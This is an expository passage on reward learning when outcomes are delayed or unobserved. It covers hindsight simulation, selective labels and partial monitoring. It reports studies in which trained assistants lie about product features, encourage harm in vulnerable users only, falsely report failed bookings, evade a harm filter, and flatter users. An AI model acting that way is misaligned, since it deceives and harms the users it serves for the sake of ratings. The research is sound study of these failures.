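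In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) reduce that number by merging histories that imply the same current state. They prove that when actions have fully predictable effects, merging loses nothing and the amount of data needed is of the same order as without delay. When effects are random, they bound the loss. The method assumes that each reward arrives together with the state observation, so it doesn't correct for a harm report that arrives later than everything else.

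## Ratings given before the outcome is known

People may not know for weeks whether advice about a purchase, an illness or a quarrel was good, but developers of language models seldom wait that long to collect ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard training method, people compare or score a model's answers shortly after reading them. The developer usually trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

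Rating answers immediately avoids delayed rewards, but the rating is partly a forecast if an answer's value depends on what happens later. A rater gives a *foresight rating* before knowing the outcome and a *hindsight rating* after seeing a real or simulated one.

Raters base their forecasts largely on text that the agent wrote, so the agent can raise its score by raising the forecast without improving the outcome. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the assistant admits this, the customer leaves without buying, which is worth 0. If it falsely claims that one television has 8K, the customer buys it, expecting a value of 1 and getting −1. The lie scores 1 point higher than the truth under foresight rating and 1 point lower under hindsight rating.

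When people rate an action before its outcome is known, an agent can exploit their forecasting errors just by describing the action better. A learner that records zero for harms that have not yet surfaced also makes forecasting errors, but the agent can't exploit those with a better description, because it doesn't delay the harm.

### Foresight and hindsight values

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, formalise the difference. A conversation ends at time k, and the user then acts on the advice for N steps. The user's utility is

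U = γᵏr(sₖ, aₖ) + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺr(sₖ₊ᴺ, aₖ₊ᴺ),

where s is the state of the world, a is the user's action and r reflects the user's preferences. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, including anything the assistant led them to believe. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility of a user with state of mind z when the world is actually in state s. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from the user's beliefs, which depend on z;

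hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from a world model's beliefs, which do not.

A *world model* is a program, such as a language model, that predicts what will happen after an action. In both formulas, z influences what the user does, such as which television they buy. In the foresight value, z also determines the world the user imagines when they picture owning the television, so a false claim can raise this value without changing what the user does. To raise the hindsight value, the assistant has to get the user to do something that turns out well in the world model.

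In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a user talks to the assistant and makes a choice, a world model simulates the result, and only then does a rater score the assistant. Because the result is simulated, nobody is harmed by a bad purchase. The method requires the world model's beliefs to be independent of the assistant's output. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant then has no incentive to distort the simulation, even if the world model makes mistakes, because its output cannot affect those mistakes. When the world model is a language model, they suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

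### Where the simulation can go wrong

An independent simulation can still be wrong. Suppose it gives the opposite of the true outcome with probability e. A television without 8K then appears to be worth 2e − 1 on average, compared with 0 for buying nothing, so misleading the customer earns more reward only if e is above one half. Random errors are tolerable up to that point, much like the errors of automatic checkers in RLVR. But if the world model always simulates a certain brand as having 8K when it doesn't, e is 1 for that brand. Training then rewards the assistant for steering customers towards it, so the assistant can learn to exploit the mistake even though it can't change it.

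If the world model is given the conversation, it may treat the false claim about 8K as true and simulate a satisfied owner. The score then depends on the assistant's description again. Hiding the conversation is easy when the outcome depends on a television's resolution, which doesn't change with what anyone said about it. It is harder in tutoring or emotional support, where the words themselves partly cause the outcome. In the method of Liang and colleagues, the rater is also given both the conversation and the simulated outcome, so a friendly manner could still raise the score above what the outcome deserves.

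A simulation can also stop too early. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible difference is 10. Stopping after 10 steps can cause an error of up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 steps an error of up to 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible difference is 100, and stopping after 50 steps can still cause an error of up to 60. The bound covers only the missing steps and assumes that the simulated ones are accurate.

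Without discounting, the bound gives no guarantee. In the earlier example, a perfectly accurate four-step simulation would still make the shortcut look better than the careful action. Longer simulations reduce this error, but rewarding later outcomes may also encourage an agent to game them with multi-step plans.

### Experiments with simulated and real customers

Liang and colleagues tested hindsight training on three tasks, in which an assistant helps a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer has three options, each with a price and eight features, and one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the assistant sees the table of features, some of which are marked as unspecified. True utility is 0 if the customer chooses nothing and −1 if the choice fails the requirement. If the choice meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price of any option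 that meets it divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television was available for $1,438 gets 0.77.

They trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two assistants had given better service. In a separate check, its preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

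They used two algorithms. PPO lets the language model generate new answers throughout training and scores them with a reward model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) adjusts the language model on a fixed set of comparisons and needs no reward model. For Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Feedback in training | Algorithm | Satisfaction | True utility |
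|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, weaker simulator | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases have negative utility, and none scores below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71 per cent of the customers bought something that failed their requirement. Those customers would have done better to leave without buying anything, yet satisfaction was almost at its maximum. With Llama-3-8B on restaurants and courses, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

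The weaker simulator was Llama-2-7B itself. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but most of the benefit remained, which supports the claim that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. The task was easy to simulate, though, because the outcome depended mainly on whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting how a career change will turn out is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with several stages may need more elaborate simulations.

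Most of their tests used *partial hindsight*, in which buyers learn about the product they bought but not about the alternatives. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant presented a $950 model as the only suitable one, although it had information showing that a $770 model also had them. The customer got the racks but couldn't discover the overpayment, because the simulated outcome, though correct, left out the comparison with the cheaper model.

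The effects of training extended beyond shopping. On the TrustLLM trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on tasks that check for made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an assistant's claims with its private product information in a similar marketplace, and reported that RLHF can make assistants more likely to make claims without regard for truth.

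Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people recruited online. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other trained with DPO on hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and saw answers the models had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as a regretted purchase.

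| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings differed by 0.05, about a third of the standard error, so a company comparing them on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Among users of the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the immediate rating did not correlate significantly with true utility. The participants were not spending their own money and learned the outcome within minutes, so the study measures how knowing an outcome changes a rating, not how people feel after months with a bad purchase.

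### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose four settings where they expected problems: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. The starting model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, users could not see errors, and the model often told them that a failed booking had succeeded.

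In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to them and still behaved appropriately with everyone else. A small minority can have this effect because the model can adapt its answer to the user. Suppose vulnerable users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, and other users do the reverse. Encouraging everyone earns an average of 0.02 and giving everyone honest advice earns 0.98, but treating the two groups differently earns 1. In the main experiment, the user descriptions hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but Williams and colleagues found the same effect without that hint.

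Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users and the original. Adding safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped falsely claiming success and instead subtly tried to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

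Williams and colleagues gave several reasons why feedback can mislead: harm may appear only after the rating, and people may reward flattery or fail to notice an error. Their experiments used conversations of one or two exchanges and didn't separate these causes. The users were all simulated, and in the setting on risky actions, those who took the harmful action had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The results show what training on such ratings can do to a model, but not how often real users give them.

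### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

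The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes, including fresher data and changes to the use of memory. The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

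OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same week. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. OpenAI was more cautious about the cause in its second account. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

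These accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI released, which tests it relied on and when it reversed the update. They are weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI released several changes at once. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it had no test for sycophancy and so could not tell which of them increased it. Even the three changes that OpenAI named can be combined in eight ways, and separating their effects would mean training and testing several of those combinations. Outsiders cannot do this because they lack the training data and the intermediate models. OpenAI also has a stake in how the public sees the episode.

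The accounts also contain no measurements of what happened to users later, so we can't tell from them how much delayed harm followed. OpenAI identified the problem within days, from early use and feedback, which shows that its A/B test had missed behaviour the company considered harmful.

### Evidence that isolates the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that most evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational and doesn't separate causes. They derive the condition under which a reward increases it. Their analysis assumes that training finds the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the original model. In the simplest case, answers that endorse a user's false belief all have reward r₁ and corrections all have reward r₀. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by

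exp(β(r₁ − r₀)),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. If the original model endorses false beliefs in 20 per cent of its answers and the multiplier is 2.7, the trained model does so in 40 per cent. If raters prefer corrections, the multiplier is below 1 and sycophancy falls.

When rewards vary within each group, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy under strong optimisation, even if corrections score higher on average. A model that almost never endorses false beliefs before this training changes little. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments and that these gaps predicted the direction of the change in sycophancy.

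Meta ran a more controlled test of training on user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted "Love" reactions, a heart users can attach to a message. They then randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

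| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since users tend to leave one when a conversation ends well. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Only the weight changed, so Han and colleagues can attribute these differences to the Love reward. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret because a larger weight on Love also left less training for helpfulness.

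The reward model predicted Love reactions (hearts) well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they were associated with later use: when the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. But that relationship came from models that had not been trained to earn hearts. A model can earn a heart by ending a conversation without making the user more likely to return.

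*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Some had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, and these users often expressed regret. The share was above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. This fits the difference between hindsight and foresight ratings, since someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to give the answer a thumbs-down. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a different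 answer, and people who choose to leave ratings may not be typical.

A poor rating signal doesn't necessarily produce a poor reward model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting from more answers didn't substantially change the share of harmful ones, so the reward model neither strongly favoured harmful answers nor reliably rejected them.

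### Training on later outcomes

An alternative is to reward what happens to users later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for AI companies to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being, using outcomes such as less regret and progress towards personal goals. They explain that companies rarely do this now because measuring such outcomes requires following users for days or weeks, it is hard to tell which answer made the difference, and revenue often depends on continued use even when using the assistant less would be better for the user.

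Training on predictions of later behaviour is a partial solution. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) applies this to a recommender system. Its ideal reward is 1 if the user returns within a set time and 0 otherwise, but the system trains on predictions of whether the user will open an item and what they will do next. This signal covers a longer period than a single click, but it is still a forecast, and users can return to a service without benefiting from it.

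Tutoring offers a clearer example, since a tutor who gives away the answer solves today's problem but may teach nothing. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained language models as mathematics tutors and rewarded them for a student's result on a similar problem after the lesson. The student was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main part of the reward was

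(score after − score before)/(1 − score before),

so a student who improves from 40 to 55 per cent earns the tutor 0.25.

If the student could reread the tutor's messages during the test, the tutor could raise the score by stating the solution. Macina and colleagues therefore hid the tutor's messages and left only the student's own. This applies the principle of independent simulation to a case where the simulator needs part of the conversation. They also had another language model judge whether the tutor gave away the solution or made factual errors, and penalised the tutor if it did.

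Testing later learning did not by itself stop the tutor from giving away solutions. The smallest tutor gave away the solution in 31 per cent of lessons with the penalties and 61 per cent without them, yet the average gain was similar, at 0.25 and 0.23 respectively. The simulated student improved by about the same amount whether it worked out the answer or copied it, so the reward gave the tutor almost no incentive to stop.

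Training did encourage some good teaching. The share of the tutor's moves that asked students to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent. But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently, because the benefits of that appear over several problems. The reward counted what happened after the tutor's answer, but only until the end of one problem. Macina and colleagues compared training with and without penalties using one run of each, and did not test whether human students learned more.

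Data on people's later outcomes are often missing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37.1 per cent, completed the second survey. Suppose 20 per cent of the original group had become worse off, but only a fifth of those users replied. About 41 per cent of the others would have to reply to give the same overall response rate, and about 11 per cent of the replies would come from users who were worse off. A model trained on those replies would be trained on data that showed about half the true rate of harm. The study used a statistical correction for selective dropout, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who did not reply.

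## Rewards recorded only for some actions

A learner's own actions often determine which outcomes are recorded. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A factory that skips a pollution check records the money it saves but not the damage. The first gap can make a learner too cautious, because it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid, while the second can make it take too many risks, because skipping the check looks better than it is.

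A learner that sees outcomes only for the actions it takes can stay too cautious. Suppose 90 per cent of a new group of applicants would repay, but the first two borrowers default, which happens one time in a hundred. A bank that relies on its own record will estimate the group's repayment rate at zero, refuse everyone else in the group and never see evidence that it was wrong. A bank that overestimates the rate keeps lending, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate.

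An agent can stay too optimistic about the actions it takes if their harms go unrecorded. This leads to reward hacking, because an agent that overestimates a shortcut keeps taking it, and each try adds another payoff to the record but no harm.

### Selective labels

Statisticians call outcomes *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines whether they are recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds loans, school admissions and job applications, and describes training only on accepted cases as the naive solution. A judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file, so released defendants may be safer than detained defendants with identical files.

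Differences between judges can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Out of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to return, and a lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to return. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 20 include 6 who fail to return, or 30 per cent. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea formally. This comparison can't recover the outcomes of the 20 defendants whom both judges would detain.

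De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the file contains everything the judge knew. Dividing by the chance of release, for example, is impossible for defendants whom no judge would release. They propose using the experts' agreement instead, by training the learner as if the types of case that experts consistently reject would have had bad outcomes. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the learner reproduces it.

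### Four rules for a missing reward

A learner can count a missing reward as zero, drop the case, fill in a model's estimate or assume the worst. To compare these rules, suppose the shortcut still gives a reward of 1 every time but now causes a harm of 4 in half the tries. Its true value is still 1 − 2 = −1. The careful action is worth 0.6 and does no harm. The learner knows which tries somebody inspected, and an inspection immediately shows whether the try caused harm.

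Let q₁ be the chance of inspecting a harmful try and q₀ the chance of inspecting a harmless one. Under random inspection, both equal q. The table compares random inspection of 10 per cent of tries with two other patterns that have the same overall rate. In one, inspectors see mostly harmful tries because victims complain. In the other, they see mostly harmless ones because people hide the damage.

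| Rule for an uninspected try | Value of the shortcut | q₁ = q₀ = 10% | q₁ = 19%, q₀ = 1% | q₁ = 1%, q₀ = 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the harm as zero | 1 − 2q₁ | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Drop the try | 1 − 4q₁/(q₁ + q₀) | −1.00 | −2.80 | 0.80 |
| Fill in the average harm of inspected tries | 1 − 4q₁/(q₁ + q₀) | −1.00 | −2.80 | 0.80 |
| Assume a harm of 4 | −3 + 2q₀ | −2.80 | −2.98 | −2.62 |

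Counting missing harms as zero makes the shortcut look better than the careful action in all three columns. The rule is unbiased only if the uninspected tries do no harm, which here means inspectors catch every harmful try.

Dropping uninspected tries is unbiased if inspection doesn't depend on the harm and at least some tries get inspected. Inspecting a random 1 per cent of tries would be enough, though the learner would need ten times as many tries as it would with 10 per cent inspected. Weighting each recorded harm by one over its chance of being recorded, as for delayed harms, also gives −1. But if people hide the damage, dropping the uninspected tries leads the learner to choose the shortcut.

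A model improves on dropping the uninspected tries only if it uses information about the circumstances of each try. Suppose half the tries happen at night, when 80 per cent do harm, and half by day, when 20 per cent do. Inspectors see 2 per cent of the night tries and 18 per cent of the day tries. Dropping the uninspected tries gives a harm rate of 26 per cent and a value of −0.04 for the shortcut. A model that estimates night and day separately gives the correct harm rate of 50 per cent and the correct value of −1.

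The model is unbiased if it describes the data correctly and inspection meets two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded circumstances, inspection must not depend on the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being inspected. If nobody inspects at night, for example, the model can only extrapolate from daytime cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses these two inspection conditions.

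A learner that assumes the worst never overestimates the shortcut, provided that 4 is the largest possible harm. But it also needs a rule for the careful action. If inspectors see 10 per cent of careful tries and the learner assumes a harm of 4 in the rest, it values the careful action at 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0. It values the shortcut at −2.8, so it still chooses the shortcut. When two actions have the same inspection rate, the worst-case rule subtracts the same amount from both, so it ranks them in the same order as counting missing harms as zero. The rule protects the learner only if inspectors see a larger share of careful tries than of shortcut tries, or if the designer knows that the careful action can't do this kind of harm.

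Without any assumption about how inspectors choose which shortcuts to inspect, the 10 per cent record shows only that the shortcut's value lies between −2.8 and 0.8. The careful action's value of 0.6 is inside that range, and more tries at the same inspection rate won't narrow the range. If the designer knows that the careful action is harmless, randomly inspecting more than 20 per cent of shortcuts would show that the careful action is better, because the shortcut's highest possible value would then be below 0.6.

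Setting missing rewards to zero can be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the reward scale. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on fixed datasets in which only some steps had rewards, and set the missing rewards to zero. This often worked better than estimating them with a model. They had shifted the scale so that zero was the lowest possible reward, which made the rule pessimistic. If harms are recorded as negative rewards, the same rule is optimistic, because it treats steps with missing rewards as harmless.

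Yu and colleagues also found that the wrong labels leave the ranking intact if the labelled steps are a random sample of all steps, as in the earlier example of losing a random half of all rewards. As tasks get longer, the error from having little data grows faster than the error from wrong rewards, so adding a large unlabelled dataset can help even though its rewards are wrong.

### Inspecting the most suspicious cases

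Inspectors often choose cases by predicted harm, as insurers do when they investigate the claims that a model rates most likely to be fraudulent, which is their typical practice. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), the insurer chooses claims using only recorded information, and the usual formula for updating the model is still correct, as it would be if the insurer had picked claims at random.

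The insurer may still never learn which claims are fraudulent, because it keeps investigating the same kind of claim. In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, always choosing the most suspicious claims could leave the model permanently wrong. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, appeared to lead to the right model. They conjecture general conditions for this but don't prove them.

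### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* is a simple model of a learner that sees outcomes for only some of its actions. The learner tastes or discards each apple in turn, and loses 1 point for tasting a rotten apple or discarding a good one. It finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares this with spam filtering, because users seldom check the messages a filter blocks.

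Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2000, showed how to adapt a learner designed for full feedback. If the original learner tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones, the adapted learner makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

mistakes over T apples. With M₊ = M₋ = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 642, compared with 20 under full feedback.

Only wrongly discarded apples cause the increase, because tasting a rotten apple reveals the mistake at once. Suppose the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with a small probability ε. On average, the extra tasting adds at most εT mistakes. The learner repeats each of the M₋ wrong discards about 1/ε times before discovering it, which adds about M₋/ε mistakes in total. The sum is smallest at ε = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋). In the example, the learner tastes about one in 32 of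 the apples it would have discarded. A bank could do the same by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse.

The number of mistakes depends on what the learner is looking for. Suppose there are infinitely many varieties of apple. If exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it finds that variety, and makes only one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of apples, because the learner has to keep tasting apples that are probably rotten. With full feedback, the learner needs to make only one mistake in either situation. Raman and colleagues prove that when a fixed rule labels every apple correctly, the number of mistakes is always either bounded, of order √T or of order T. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner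 choose the order in which it judges the apples. They found a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than log T.

Random tasting works because taking the action reveals the outcome. If nobody ever inspects the shortcut, another try reveals nothing.

### Partial monitoring

*Partial monitoring* covers both kinds of gap. A finite partial monitoring game has finitely many actions and outcomes, a table of losses and a table of signals. The learner knows both tables in advance. In each round, an adversary chooses an outcome and the learner chooses an action. The learner then sees the signal for that combination but not the loss.

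*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted most games with two outcomes into four classes by the lowest regret a learner can guarantee. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for all finite games. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Class | Regret over T rounds | For T = 1,000,000 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
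| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is always at least as good as the others |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | The learner can compare the leading actions without taking clearly worse ones |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Comparing them requires a clearly worse action |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | No action provides the information needed |

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the classes with a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has a loss of 0, but neither reveals whether the message was spam. Answering "don't know" has a loss of c and does reveal this. If c is 0, the filter can always answer "don't know" and has no regret. If c is above 0 but no more than ½, the game is easy, and if c is above ½, it is hard.

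The threshold is ½ because a filter that cannot tell which messages are spam loses ½ per guess on average. If the loss from asking is at most ½, asking is no worse than such a guess, so the filter can learn with little extra loss when it is most uncertain. Above ½, asking always loses more than guessing would. Asking n times then adds about n to the total loss and leaves an error of about 1/√n in the estimated share of spam, which can add T/√n over the T rounds of the game. The sum n + T/√n is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3).

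Apple tasting with two fixed actions is an easy game because tasting is both sensible and informative. The spam game becomes hopeless if the filter has no "don't know" option, because it then gets the same signal whichever action it takes.

### A harm that no action reveals

The learning problem becomes a hopeless game if nobody can observe the shortcut's harm. Suppose the learner could be in either of two worlds. In one, the shortcut causes a harm of 2 every time, so it is worth −1. In the other, it is harmless and worth 1. The careful action is worth 0.6 in both. In either world, the learner observes a payoff of 1 after every shortcut and 0.6 after every careful action.

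Because the observations are identical, the learner must behave identically in both worlds. Let x be the average share of rounds in which it takes the shortcut. Its regret over T rounds is

1.6xT in the harmful world and 0.4(1 − x)T in the harmless world.

A small x lowers the first loss and raises the second. Both equal 0.32T at x = 0.2. Every learner therefore loses at least 0.32 per round on average in one of the two worlds, however long it runs. Always choosing the careful action guarantees 0.6 per round but gives up 0.4 per round if the shortcut is harmless.

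The general test that Lattimore and Szepesvári use gives the same answer. The learner assigns a number to each combination of action and signal. Two actions are comparable if a single choice of numbers works for every outcome, meaning that the numbers for the signals the outcome produces add up to the difference between the two actions' losses. Here both worlds produce the same signals, so the sum is the same in both. But the careful action is better by 1.6 in one world and worse by 0.4 in the other, so no choice of numbers works.

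As with the four-step records earlier, neither a correction based only on logged data nor a reward model trained on the log can distinguish the two worlds. The designer needs either outside knowledge, such as a limit on how much harm the shortcut could do, or a new source of observations. For example, if the learner could inspect a shortcut by giving up an extra 0.5 in reward, the game would be hard instead of hopeless, with regret of order T^(2/3).

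Inspecting some tries may still not be enough if the log contains only the harms that inspectors found. The log will have one report per 200 tries if a harm of 4 occurs in half the tries and 1 per cent are inspected, or if the same harm occurs in one try out of 20 and 10 per cent are inspected. The shortcut is worth −1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so taking it is right only in the second. Logging the inspections that found nothing would distinguish the two cases.

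### Shortages and abstentions

In some systems, the feedback shows that an action failed but not how badly. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) studies a cloud service whose operator has to set computing capacity before knowing the demand. If demand exceeds capacity, the operator sees only that there was a shortage.

They prove that capacity falls when the learner combines complete past data with new data only from periods without shortages. Suppose demand is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and capacity starts at the average, 0.5. Demand then averages 0.25 in the periods without a shortage. A learner that gives this figure and the true historical average equal weight lowers capacity to 0.375. Repeating the calculation moves capacity toward one third, at which point two thirds of all periods have a shortage. If the learner uses only the new data,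 capacity halves each time and approaches zero.

Their method uses a model with a bell-shaped distribution to estimate how far demand probably exceeded capacity. It multiplies the penalty by a factor that grows with each consecutive shortage. Under the assumed distribution, raising capacity after a shortage always improves the estimated reward.

Chen and colleagues tested the method by replaying demand records from Alibaba's cloud service and hiding demand whenever it exceeded the chosen capacity. Removing the filled-in rewards raised the average error by 55 to 115 per cent across three workloads. Removing only the growing penalty raised it by 40 to 113 per cent, so most of the benefit depended on the penalty. The full method had the smallest error on every workload, though a variant with a different forecaster had a lower total cost on one. The method can respond to a shortage because the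 operator sees that it happened, but it couldn't respond to a harm that left no trace.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies a learner that can abstain from predicting. An adversary mixes any number of strange cases into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner can abstain on strange cases without penalty, but abstaining on an ordinary case counts as an error. In the censored version, the learner sees the correct answer only if it makes a prediction.

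Over T rounds, the learner can provably keep wrong predictions to order T^(3α) and wrong abstentions to about T^(1−α), for any α between 0 and ⅓. With α = ¼, both are of order T^(3/4), so the rate of each kind of error approaches zero as T grows. These guarantees are nearly the same as when the learner sees every answer.

The algorithm combines many simple predictors and removes any that makes too many observed mistakes. Mistakes go unseen when the whole system abstains, but they do no damage because the system doesn't act on them. The theorem assumes that a fixed rule from a known and sufficiently simple class gives the correct answer in every case. It also assumes that every prediction reveals the correct answer, so it doesn't cover harms that stay hidden after the learner acts. The algorithm uses far too many predictors to run in practice, so the theorem shows that learning is possible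 but doesn't provide a usable method.

### Choosing which rewards to label

When a designer can make only a few inspections, it matters what they inspect. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) started with fixed datasets that contained no rewards and chose a limited number of states to label. They set the remaining rewards to zero or to the lowest possible value and then trained a policy. The best selections included dangerous states, such as traps, early on, even when only a few states could be labeled.

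Random labelling did badly on CliffWalk, a standard task in which the agent has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. With 30 per cent of states labelled, choosing them at random led to an average return of −1,275, compared with −93 when choosing states that the current policy often visited. This is probably because a policy drawn to an unlabelled danger visits it often, so the danger soon gets a label. Random labelling worked better in another task, where the agent had to pass through a rarely visited doorway between two rooms.

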